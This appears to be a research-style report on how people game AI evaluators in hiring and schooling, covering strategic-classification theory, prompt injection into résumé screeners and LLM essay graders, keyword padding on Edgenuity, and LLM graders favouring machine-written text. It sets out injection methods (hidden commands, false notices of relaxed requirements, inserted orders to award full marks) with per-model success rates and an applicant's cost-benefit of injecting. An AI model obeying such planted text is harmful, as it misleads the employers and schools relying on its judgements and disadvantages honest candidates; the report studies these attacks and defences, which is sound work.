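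### When changing a score is worth the cost

Strategic classification is the part of machine learning theory about people who change what they present in response to the rule used to judge them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with an example about school admissions. The number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child will do at school. But if a school started admitting children on that basis, parents could fill the attic with books that nobody reads, and the number would no longer predict how well their children will do.

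They treat this as a game with two moves. First the institution publishes a rule *f*, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Then a person with features *x* may present different features *x'*, at a cost *c(x, x')*. The person makes the change if the gain in outcome exceeds the cost:

f(x') − f(x) > c(x, x')

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected person will change if that secures acceptance at a cost below 2. Someone the rule already accepts has no reason to change.

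Suppose an employer's software scores résumés from 0 to 100, and the employer wants the people whose honest score is above 70. Suppose also that inflating a score takes time and trouble, so applicants will add almost 20 points, but no more, if this gets them accepted. With a cut-off of 70, everyone with an honest score above 50 gets in. If the employer anticipates this and raises the cut-off to 90, only applicants with honest scores above 70 will reach it. The employer then gets the people it wanted, although those with honest scores between 70 and 90 have to inflate them to get in.

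*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) tests how much such foresight can help, reproducing an experimental setting from Hardt and colleagues that used data on review spam from a Brazilian social network. A classifier that ignored gaming was 81 percent accurate on unmanipulated data, but only about 54 percent accurate once people could respond to it, when guessing would have given 50 percent. A classifier trained to expect the response reached about 80 percent under the same conditions. The responses were simulated with an assumed cost of gaming, so the results show what foresight can achieve when the institution has a good estimate of that cost.

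Raising the cut-off score works against manipulation when weak applicants need more effort than strong ones to reach it. A hidden sentence takes the same few minutes to add whether the applicant's honest score is 20 or 69, so if it works on the software, no cut-off will keep weak applicants out while letting strong ones in.

The main drawback of hidden text is the risk of getting caught. In the interview example, suppose that discovery always means rejection and that the applicant cares only about this one job. If the sentence works as well as it did under DeepSeek, an applicant who escapes notice has an 89 percent chance of an interview, compared with about 30 percent for an honest applicant. Injecting then improves the applicant's chances unless the risk of discovery is above about 66 percent, because a 34 percent chance of escaping notice times 89 percent is about 30 percent.

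That assumes the sentence reaches a model it can sway. If it did so at only one employer in ten, the injector's chance before any risk of discovery would be 0.1 × 89 + 0.9 × 30, or about 36 percent. A 16 percent risk of discovery would then cancel the advantage. Nobody knows the real proportion, but if recruiters are right that the trick seldom works, even fairly modest checking would make it lower an applicant's chances overall.

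Employers could also keep their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues do not consider this a robust solution, because details leak out and outsiders can learn about a rule by watching whom it accepts. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add that secrecy favors insiders who know how the system works.

### Rules that reward real effort

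People can raise a score by gaming it or by improving the skills it is meant to measure. An applicant who sees that a job requires SQL might hide the word in a résumé or learn SQL. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when an institution can design a rule that makes learning SQL the better choice.

Their main example is a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Studying improves both marks. Cheating improves only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet improves only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them. If only the test counts, cheating earns 3 points an hour and studying earns 2. If both marks count equally, studying earns 4 points an hour, while cheating and copying still earn 3. The teacher can therefore make studying the best choice by counting both marks, even though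 it is the slower way to raise either one.

This is possible when

(study's effect on the test ÷ cheating's effect on the test) + (study's effect on homework ÷ copying's effect on homework) ≥ 1

Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33. If the tricks added 5 points an hour, the sum would be 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8. A student could then get the same marks from 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying as from an hour of study, with 12 minutes to spare. No choice of weights would make this student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some rule that rewards higher marks can produce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too, so a more complicated rule wouldn't help either.

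Suppose an employer evaluates applicants by combining a keyword score with a work test. Learning a skill improves both, but hiding a keyword takes almost no effort, so the ratio for the keyword score is close to zero. To meet the condition, the ratio for the work test must then be about 1 or higher, meaning that an hour of learning must improve the test result at least as much as an hour spent on any trick. The employer can then make learning worthwhile by giving the test enough weight. If the test doesn't meet this standard, the employer needs a better one, because changing the weights will not help.

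Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that people know the rule and always want a higher score. Job applicants rarely know what software evaluates them, and many only need to get past a cut-off. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who want a reasonably high chance of passing and may not fully understand the rule or how their effort affects the result.

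### What stricter rules cost honest people

The employer who raised the cut-off from 70 to 90 got the right people, but at their expense. An applicant with an honest score of 75 would have passed the old cut-off without inflating it. To pass the new one, they have to add 15 points, at a cost of 1.5, only because the employer expects everyone to inflate their scores.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden and define it as the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. They prove that if an institution raises its accuracy above what it would get from the rule that is best when nobody games, the social burden rises too. The proof assumes that the cost of looking like a better candidate increases with how much better one has to look. Most earlier work looked only for the most accurate rule, which,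 among the rules worth considering, also puts the greatest burden on qualified people. Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should often choose a rule between that one and the one that is best when nobody games.

The burden is also unequal. Suppose another applicant has an honest score of 75 but needs twice as much effort to gain each point, perhaps because nobody has explained how the software works. Reaching 90 would take this person 3 units of effort, which is more than acceptance is worth. The employer loses a qualified applicant who would have passed with a cut-off of 70. Milli and colleagues show that when one group needs more effort than another to raise its scores, raising the cut-off never narrows the gap between them and generally widens it.

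The same can happen when the costs are equal but the measure is less accurate for one group. One of their examples is grammatical mistakes in a job application, which may be a sign of carelessness in a native English speaker, but which a careful non-native speaker may also make. Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so a higher cut-off increased the burden on creditworthy black applicants more than on creditworthy white applicants. The scores and repayments were real, but Milli and colleagues assumed the cost of raising a score.

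In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a rule to a résumé-screening prompt that told the model to reject anyone who was trying to cheat. The rule made manipulation less successful, but the share of honest candidates whom the model accepted fell from 46.2 to 33.7 percent, so about a quarter of those who would previously have passed no longer did.

### Realistic résumés and newer models

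The numbers from Baxi and colleagues are a poor guide to an applicant's real chances. The study tested one job, pools of only ten candidates and two models, neither of which is among the strongest today. The candidates' qualifications differed only in years of experience, and all of them met the minimum. Real résumés also differ in other ways, such as references, and these differences could outweigh the effect of an added sentence or, if they are hard for the model to compare, increase it.

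However, employers often choose among nearly equal candidates, as in Mike Peditto's example of the employer with 50 good résumés and too few interview slots. Small differences may decide who is chosen, and praise was most effective in the experiment when candidates differed only slightly.

The experiment also skipped two stages of a normal hiring process. The researchers passed the text straight to the model, so no parser could discard the sentence, and it did not matter whether the sentence was visible to a person. There was also no recruiter to notice that the top-ranked résumé did not deserve its place.

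Mu and colleagues used more realistic material, collecting 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job postings and testing 150 pairings of a job with a plausible candidate. Each model classified one candidate at a time as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if it raised the candidate to a higher class. The researchers tried hidden commands, hidden keywords, invented work experience, and false notices that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements.

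| Model | Commands | Keywords | Invented experience | False job requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

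With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 was far easier to manipulate than the older GPT-4o-mini. The amount of reasoning mattered more than the model's age. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason at length before answering cut the success rate of commands from 92 to 21 percent. An employer who turns reasoning down to save money on thousands of applications may therefore be making the system much easier to fool.

Invented experience worked better than hidden keywords on all six configurations. Hidden keywords are popular with real applicants, but they succeeded less than 14 percent of the time on the four configurations not set to minimal reasoning. They may still be useful against older software that simply matches words, which these tests did not include.

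Mu and colleagues also tested whether manipulation could help clearly unsuitable candidates. Three people with experience hiring for software jobs assessed 61 pairs and unanimously rejected 19 candidates. The models agreed with these rejections in 94.7 percent of cases without manipulation, but with it they moved 42.2 percent of these candidates into one of the two higher classes. The sample is small and covers only the easiest cases to reject, since the human judges agreed on only 20 of the 61 pairs.

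The models' decisions also differed on honest résumés. On the same 463 pairs, one model accepted 80.3 percent of candidates and another accepted 19.9 percent. An applicant's chances can depend as much on which model the employer uses as on anything hidden in the file.

Because the models judged candidates separately, one person's success did not push anyone else down. The study therefore cannot show what happens when many people inject prompts. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made texts compete in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, but the texts were search results, not résumés. Larger models were generally easier to manipulate than smaller ones from the same family. An older type of model, which uses separate components to read the input and write the output, was much more resistant.

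They also found that attacks with a high success rate did not always do much harm to the ranking as a whole. An attack that moves one irrelevant document above another counts as a success, even though the best results may still be at the top. Likewise, a manipulated résumé that rises from 90th to 60th matters much less to an employer than one that takes the last interview slot.

Tests of newer models on other tasks show no simple trend. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), inserted instructions strongly inflated the scores that several models gave to research papers, but had little effect on GPT-5.4. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of AI agents, attacks succeeded 26.3 percent of the time against GPT-5, 12.6 percent against GPT-5.4, and only 8.4 percent against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

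None of these tests used the leading models of late 2026 to rank competing résumés. Barach reports that every attack succeeded against an unprotected résumé screener, but the screener was a simulation programmed to obey inserted orders, so the result is weak evidence about any real model. Employers who want to know how vulnerable their own system is have to test it with the model and reasoning setting they use. Baxi and colleagues recommend including several manipulated résumés in the same pool, since a test with only one cannot show how the ranking changes when several applicants manipulate their résumés.

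## Applicants who adapt visible words and behaviour to the machine

Applicants can influence an AI evaluator through words and behaviour that the recruiter can also see. They can have a chatbot write their résumé, describe themselves as the sort of person they think the software will rate highly, or rehearse a smile for the camera. These adaptations can affect who gets an interview, even though a scan for hidden text would find nothing and every statement in the application may be true.

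### LLMs that favour machine-written résumés

Many applicants now use an LLM to write or polish their résumés, and some employers use one to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether a model favours its own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before LLMs were common and removed the summary at the top, which typically describes the person's experience and goals in about 50 words. Nine LLMs each wrote a replacement from the rest of the résumé.

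Each model then compared its own summary with the applicant's and chose the stronger one. It saw only the two summaries, in random order, with no job posting. Both described the same person, so a consistent preference had to come from the writing. The researchers kept the models' summaries within the usual range of lengths because LLMs tend to favour longer text.

Xu and colleagues measured a model's preference for its own summaries by subtracting how often it picked the applicant's summary from how often it picked its own, so a model that picked its own 91 percent of the time and the applicant's 9 percent would have a preference of 82 percentage points. Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries, by 26 to 98 points. Some of this preference may have reflected better writing, since an LLM can write more clearly than many applicants. But after the researchers adjusted for length,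 tone, vocabulary and other measurable features, the larger models still had preferences of 67 to 82 points, and the smaller models had weaker ones.

People also compared some of the pairs, and the three models in this test consistently chose their own summaries even when people judged the applicant's to be better. This evidence is more limited, because only three people judged each model's summaries against the applicants', with 30 pairs each.

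Much of this "self-preference" may be a preference for a style that many LLMs share. The effect was far weaker when the competing summary came from another LLM, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own by 39 points. If evaluators do favour a shared style, applicants benefit from using a good LLM and don't need to guess which one the employer uses. The study did not compare applicants' own summaries with those of an LLM other than the evaluator, which would settle the question. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also reports a preference for the output of particular models, regardless of the candidate's quality.

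To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool had ten résumés from five candidates, who each appeared once with their own summary and once with one written by the evaluating model. The model chose four résumés for interview, so without any preference it would have picked two of each kind on average. Résumés with the model's summary were 23 to 60 percent more likely to reach the shortlist, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting. They took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places if these figures are ratios, or 2.6 to 3.5 if they are differences between probabilities, like the paper's other figures. The writing would probably matter less in a real pool, where candidates' qualifications differ.

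Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to tell the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. The second was to take a majority vote among the evaluator and two very small models that had little or no preference for their own writing.

| Evaluator | Original preference | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 points | 61 points | 30 points |
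| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79 points | 30 points | 23 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 points | 60 points | 29 points |

Halving the preference does not show that the vote leads to better choices. Replacing the two small models with coin tosses would also halve it, because the coins would sometimes outvote the evaluator. Xu and colleagues measured only how far the preference fell, and an employer would also need to know whether the panel still picks the better résumé.

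### How people describe themselves to an AI

Applicants change what they say about themselves as well as how they write it. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found, across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, that people who think an AI is assessing them emphasise their analytical side and play down intuition and emotion. The paper calls this the "AI assessment effect".

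In one study, 1,138 people rated how analytically they approach tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 among those who expected no assessment, 5.60 among those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. People therefore adjusted their answers more than twice as much for an AI as for a human.

Another study tested 1,789 people whose answers determined whether they could join a pool of paid research participants. They ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to between 10 and 26, and a lower total means that people described themselves as more analytical. People who expected an algorithm to assess them described themselves as more analytical, with a median total of 16, compared with 18 for those who expected a person. The difference was small but statistically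 clear.

Real freelancers also rated themselves as more analytical when the assessor was an AI. Goergen and colleagues advertised two event-planning jobs on the platform Upwork that were identical except that one had an AI assessor and the other a human. On a scale from intuitive to analytical, the 278 applicants rated themselves 4.41 on average for the AI-assessed job and 4.02 for the human-assessed one. The platform did not allow properly random assignment.

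People were responding to a belief about AI that may be wrong. The shift disappeared when participants had to write down beforehand why an algorithm might also be good at judging emotions and intuition. An applicant for a job that requires empathy could therefore be suppressing the quality the software is meant to detect.

To see how this might affect selection, Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer who accepts only people who rate themselves above 6. Twenty-seven percent of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. The cut-off is close to the average rating, so a small shift moves many people across it, and some would cross it just by answering the same questions twice. The researchers found similar patterns with other cut-offs.

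Many employers tell applicants that AI does the early screening and a human makes the final decision. This arrangement reduced the effect but did not remove it. The median total in the ranking task was 18 with an AI assessor, 19 with both and 20 with a human alone. Simply disclosing the use of AI can therefore distort what applicants say. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, an article for managers by the same researchers, recommends telling candidates what the AI evaluates. Candidates would then not have to guess, though they could still adapt to what they are told.

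### Interviews with a machine

In 2021, journalists at the German public broadcaster Bavarian Broadcasting tested software from the Munich start-up Retorio, which rated applicants' personalities from video. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that wearing glasses or sitting in front of a bookshelf changed the scores. Headscarves and pictures on the wall also changed them, according to the news item *Danke for the interview*. An applicant who knew this could have changed their personality score by moving the camera.

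The same item describes a reporter who answered Curious Thing's English-language phone interview entirely in German. The software gave her 6 out of 9 for competence in English. A third system, MyInterview, rated her a 73 percent match for a job, and a company spokesperson said the algorithm had inferred personality from her voice, not from what she said.

Some newer systems interview applicants but leave the judgement to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for real jobs to interviews with human recruiters or AI voice agents. ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025) adds that the jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer, more of them started work and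 stayed, and they were no less productive. Jabarian and Henkel attribute this to the AI interviews being more consistent and gathering more relevant information.

This is good evidence that AI can conduct a useful interview for such jobs. But people made the decisions, so it does not show that AI can judge an interview or avoid being swayed by applicants who rehearse for it.

Some applicants in the trial could also adapt by choosing their interviewer. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, a summary of related work by Jabarian and Pëllum Reshidi, says applicants choose the method they expect will make them look stronger. In the researchers' model, an employer who ignores this hires more people, including more who are badly suited to the job. If the employer treats the choice as information about the applicant, stronger candidates benefit and weaker ones do worse than under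 random assignment.

Many other applicants record answers to fixed questions, with no live interviewer and no idea what the software measures. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (Sakib, Rayasam and Dey, 2026) studied Reddit discussions of such interviews and drew on conversations with 17 people who had done them. Nine described deliberately using particular keywords. Five had exaggerated their energy or expressions, for example with forced smiles or constant eye contact, because they assumed the software was tracking their faces. One prepared "like a hackathon", with a calm face and keywords ready, because there would be no unexpected follow-up questions.

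Other adaptations were attempts to avoid unfair treatment. One non-native speaker put on an American accent because the system transcribed his own badly. A participant with ADHD said, "I spent more time prepping how to act than how to answer."

Sakib and colleagues also found 26 Reddit entries about using outside help. Some people read out answers written by an LLM, and some had an AI voice deliver them. The study cannot show how common this is, because many of the forums exist to exchange interview tips. Earlier research reviewed in the study found that people presented themselves less deceptively in recorded interviews than in live ones, but that neither people nor AI could detect such deception accurately.

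### What a tailored application used to tell employers

Employers learn about an applicant from the content of a cover letter and from the effort put into writing it, which suggests interest in the job and perhaps ability. Economists call this effort a signal. It works only if good candidates can send it more easily than weak ones, so that weak candidates do not find it worthwhile. LLMs undermine the signal by making a tailored letter easy for everyone to produce.

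Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this loss on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for one-off coding jobs with a price and a short written proposal. They used an LLM to score how closely each proposal fitted the job posting, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before LLMs were common, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the price by $26. Most jobs were small, with prices between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to pay for tailoring because it reflected effort, and workers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully.

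After LLMs spread, employers became much less willing to pay extra for workers who tailored their proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. Freelancer.com introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023. Among proposals written with the tool, the better-tailored ones tended to come from workers who had spent less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then used data from before LLMs to simulate the same market with no written signals. Without these signals, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Visible characteristics such as a worker's reputation on the platform were a poor substitute because they explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability. Workers competed on price instead, which hurt the better ones because they tended to have higher costs.

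Average wages fell by 5 percent in the simulation, but employers did slightly better overall because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires. Employers in such a market have little financial reason to repair the damage. The simulation is an extreme case because it removes writing as a signal completely and gives employers nothing to replace it. An employer filling a permanent post can still interview applicants or give them a work test.

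### Unequal tools and the two-ticket scheme

Even if every applicant uses an LLM, those with better models can gain more. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) used the same simple prompt to have several models improve technology résumés without adding facts. They then scored the results with a program that measures how closely a résumé's wording matches a job posting. For a product manager job at DoorDash, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 raised unqualified people's scores until they were indistinguishable from those of qualified people who had not used an LLM. Weaker models such as GPT-3.5 made little difference on average. Rewriting a résumé a second time with the same model also changed its score little.

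Cohen and colleagues propose that the employer rewrite every résumé with a good LLM of its own, score both versions, and use the higher score. Each applicant thus gets two "tickets". Take a qualified person whose original résumé would score too low. If their own LLM produces a passing version with probability *a* and the employer's does so with probability *e*, their chance of acceptance is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − e)

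Suppose a premium LLM gives one applicant a 60 percent chance of passing the employer's cut-off, and a free one gives an equally qualified applicant a 20 percent chance. If the employer's LLM succeeds half the time, their chances rise to 80 and 60 percent, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20. More rewrites would narrow it further. Cohen and colleagues prove that the scheme never widens the gap, provided the employer can keep the same cut-off and still exclude every unqualified applicant. An LLM that is too strong could break this condition by lifting unqualified applicants over the cut-off.

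They tested the scheme on 520 résumés from designers and project managers, counting people as qualified if their occupation matched the job. A random half could use GPT-4o. When the other half had no LLM, the scheme raised the share of qualified designers accepted from 22 to 38 percent and reduced the gap between the two halves from 27 points to 1. For project managers, the share rose only from 11 to 14 percent, and the gap fell from 10 points to 5. When the other half had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, the gap was already small and the scheme hardly changed it.

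The scheme might also offset the preference that Xu and colleagues found, because every applicant would have one version in a style the evaluator favours. Nobody has shown this, since the scorer in Cohen's test only compared words. The scheme makes access to good writing more equal, but it does not restore the signal that Galdin and Silbert describe, because an employer still cannot tell who made an effort.

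### Preparation or manipulation?

All this may well be ordinary preparation. People wore suits to interviews and asked friends to correct their letters long before LLMs existed, and participants in Goergen's study also made themselves sound more analytical for a human assessor. A résumé polished by an LLM can be as visible and accurate as one tailored the way university careers offices teach. Such polishing may even improve selection if it keeps the evaluator from marking down careful non-native speakers for their grammar.

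The case against these adaptations is that they reward knowledge of the machine over ability to do the job. In Xu's experiment, a candidate with the same career won or lost depending on who had written a few dozen words, even when people preferred the losing version. An autistic Reddit user quoted by Sakib and colleagues heard nothing back after submitting self-written answers, but got callbacks after having AI polish them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, warns of a feedback loop in which applications become more alike and evaluators prefer model-written text. Applicants would then have even more reason to learn what the software favours and less reason to write for themselves.

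If an AI evaluator overrates applications polished by an LLM, that is a serious flaw in the evaluator but weak evidence of misconduct by the applicants. An applicant whose statements are true has not misled the employer by having an LLM polish them. The employer chose the evaluator and can test it much more easily than applicants can. Applicants who refuse to adapt may lose places to others who do.

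Adaptation becomes deceptive when it gives the employer false information. People who call themselves analytical only because they think an AI will rate them higher for it are exaggerating, as many people do in interviews. A candidate who secretly reads out an LLM's answers is more deceptive, because the employer takes the answers for the candidate's own reasoning.

Employers can make that boundary clearer. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) recommends telling candidates in advance which tools they may use, and choosing the rule to suit the ability being tested. If the job requires unaided recall, the employer should say so and explain why. If engineers will use AI at work, candidates can use it in the interview too. The interviewer then tests whether they can check the result, find its faults, explain it and change it, so the interview depends much less on who wrote the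 first answer.

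## Student work marked by software

Students can work out what an AI evaluator rewards much more easily than job applicants, who rarely find out how software scored them. Students often see their scores, sometimes within a second, and they hand in more work the following week.

### A history class graded by keywords

In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, a twelve-year-old in Los Angeles named Lazare Simmons got 50 out of 100 on his first short-answer homework for an online history class. His parents found him in tears, according to The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*. His mother, Dana Simmons, a historian at the University of California, told him that some teachers grade more harshly than others. But according to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, Lazare said the mark had appeared less than a second after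 he submitted his answers, which was too fast for a teacher to have read them.

The class ran on Edgenuity, a platform that supplies schools with videos, assignments and tests. The platform showed the correct answers at the end of each assignment, and over the next few days Dana Simmons studied them alongside her son's work. She concluded that the software was checking for particular words. From then on, Lazare answered each question with two long sentences followed by a list of anything that seemed relevant, and he began to get perfect scores. For a question about how Constantinople's location strengthened the Byzantine Empire, he listed words such as "wealth", "caravan", "ship" and "India", according to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams*, which quotes the original report in The Verge.

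Edgenuity had described the scoring rule on its website. On some questions, an answer with none of the keywords earned 0 percent and an answer with at least one earned 100 percent. On others, the percentage depended on how many keywords the answer contained.

A list of words beats both versions of the rule because an extra word can add marks but never costs any. Suppose a student knows nothing about the topic and each word they guess has a 20 percent chance of being a keyword. If one keyword is enough, a single guess earns full marks 20 percent of the time. Six guesses do so 74 percent of the time:

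1 − 0.8⁶ = 0.74

The rule also ignores what the words mean together. If "ship" is a keyword, a student who writes that no ship could reach Constantinople gets full marks for a false statement. Another student could explain the city's control of trade correctly without using the keywords and get no marks.

Other students had found similar tricks. Two from different high schools told The Verge that they often pasted the question itself into the answer box, and one of them had received full credit "pretty much every time" for a whole semester. A third, who had used the platform a few years earlier, submitted batches of related words when he didn't know the answer, and this worked "more often than not". The Independent reports that another student used keywords in only some answers so that nobody would notice.

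These accounts come from one family and a few other students, so they cannot show how common the practice was. But Edgenuity's own description of the rule leaves little doubt about why it worked. According to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, more than 20,000 American schools used the platform, including 20 of the 25 largest districts, but short answers were only a small part of the work they set.

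Teachers could read the answers and change the marks, but apparently seldom did. The lists were a visible adaptation that any teacher who opened the file would have seen. Dana Simmons said her son was getting top marks because his parents had graduate degrees and an interest in technology, and that he would otherwise still be failing.

### Copied words and several answers at once

Graders that compare meanings instead of counting words can also reward students who pad their answers. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025), Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues tested this on ACTA, a program that grades short answers in medical exams. Most of them work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, an American testing body. Their data came from a real exam that medical schools in the United States and Canada gave to 24,235 students.

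A typical question describes a young man with tingling fingers and increasingly weak legs, and asks for the most likely diagnosis. ACTA searches answers that people have already graded for the one closest in meaning to the student's. If the two are similar enough, it gives the student's answer the same mark. On real answers, ACTA performs almost as well as human graders.

The researchers then simulated what a student might write without knowing the answer. Some answers were words copied from the question, and others were a chatbot's summary of the case. A third kind listed the correct diagnosis together with plausible wrong ones, an answer that is incorrect under the exam's guidelines. The table shows how often ACTA accepted each kind before and after the researchers retrained it on such answers.

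| Simulated answer | Original ACTA | Retrained on all three kinds | Retrained on the other two kinds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Correct and wrong diagnoses together | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Listing several diagnoses could help a student with partial knowledge. A student who has correctly narrowed the answer to three equally likely diagnoses has a 33 percent chance of guessing right. Listing all three would have passed the original ACTA about 44 percent of the time. After retraining, the list would pass only 4 percent of the time, so guessing one diagnosis would be much better.

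Retraining worked well even against some tricks that the program had not seen, but when the researchers left copied words out of the retraining, ACTA accepted them slightly more often than before. An exam board therefore cannot assume that training against known tricks will stop new ones. The researchers generated all the trick answers themselves and did not look for gaming by real students, so the experiment shows only what such answers could achieve.

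They also tested GPT-4 on 100 simulated answers of each kind. It accepted 1 percent of the lists of diagnoses but 11 percent of the answers made of copied words. In some of these cases, GPT-4 had worked out the disease from the clues in the question and then credited the student with the diagnosis. It also accepted 6 percent of the wrong answers in a sample of real answers.

Some newer graders based on LLMs resist crude padding. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested one that scores short essay-like answers about how to handle a situation. Meaningless extra text generally made little difference to scores, repeating long passages lowered them on average, and going off topic lowered them sharply. Lazare's list would probably have done worse on this grader than on Edgenuity. But unlike a keyword counter, an LLM also responds to instructions.

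### How much one sentence can change a grade

LLMs can grade well enough to appeal to universities with large courses. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi et al., 2026) studied a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students, each marked independently by two people. The two human graders differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35, while the best LLM setup differed from the average of their marks by 1.64 points. This comparison slightly favours the LLM, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their errors.

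The researchers then added three sentences to the grading instructions, telling the models to be harsh and withhold partial credit. Fourteen of 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, became far too severe, and three of those gave nearly every student zero. Leading commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic became stricter but remained usable on this exam.

The sentences in this experiment were ones a strict teacher might write, and the model was supposed to follow them. No student was trying to cheat. But if a short instruction from a teacher can lower the marks a model gives by so much, one that a student inserts may also be able to raise them.

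An experiment on Estonian school essays shows how large the effect can be when the grader has no safeguards. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 100 ninth-grade essays from a trial of the national exam and added a sentence to each ordering the grader to award the highest score. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then marked the essays on nine criteria worth up to three points each.

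The inserted sentence raised every essay's score, by 2 to 16 points out of 27 and by 6.43 on average. GPT-4.1 normally gave ninth-grade essays about 17.8 points, so a typical essay would have risen to about 24. The study's design may have strengthened the attack, because the model graded each of the nine criteria separately and so processed the inserted sentence nine times. Karjus and colleagues call this a small investigation of one model, and say that a human checking the grades would probably catch such insertions. That is likely for a visible sentence at the end of an essay, but less likely for one in white type.

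### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Two larger experiments in 2026 gave very different impressions of how vulnerable LLM graders are. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found that the leading models mostly ignored inserted instructions, while a team at Michigan State University found that inserted text raised the score more than half the time.

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) describes the Wharton experiment, which used 72 university students' papers and 72 longer professional research papers. The LLM gave each paper 0, 1 or 2 points on five criteria, such as structure and use of evidence, for a maximum of 10. The researchers set the scale so that ordinary papers scored near the middle, which left room for scores to rise.

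Each paper had an original version and six manipulated ones. The manipulated versions contained an instruction to give full marks, written as either a single sentence or a long paragraph and placed at the beginning, middle or end. Every model graded every version ten times, which makes 10,080 gradings per model setting. The roughly 40,000 trials that the researchers report therefore match the four settings that used frontier models, the most capable of their time. These were Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with and without a little reasoning. The smaller and older GPT-4o mini served as a comparison.

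Inserted text raised the frontier models' scores by 2.6 percentage points on average, or about a quarter of a point out of 10. It raised GPT-4o mini's scores by nearly 20 percentage points, or almost 2 points out of 10. On the longer papers, however, a paragraph of orders at the beginning or in the middle raised the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model, by more than 10 percentage points, while a paragraph at the end had no effect. GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable to orders at the end.

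GPT-5.2 resisted the inserted text even with reasoning switched off, unlike GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in the résumé tests by Mu and colleagues. The tasks and inserted text differed, so the newer model may not explain all of the improvement.

*Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) reports a Michigan State experiment in which five models graded 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. Three of the models were commercial (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and two were small open models (Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B).

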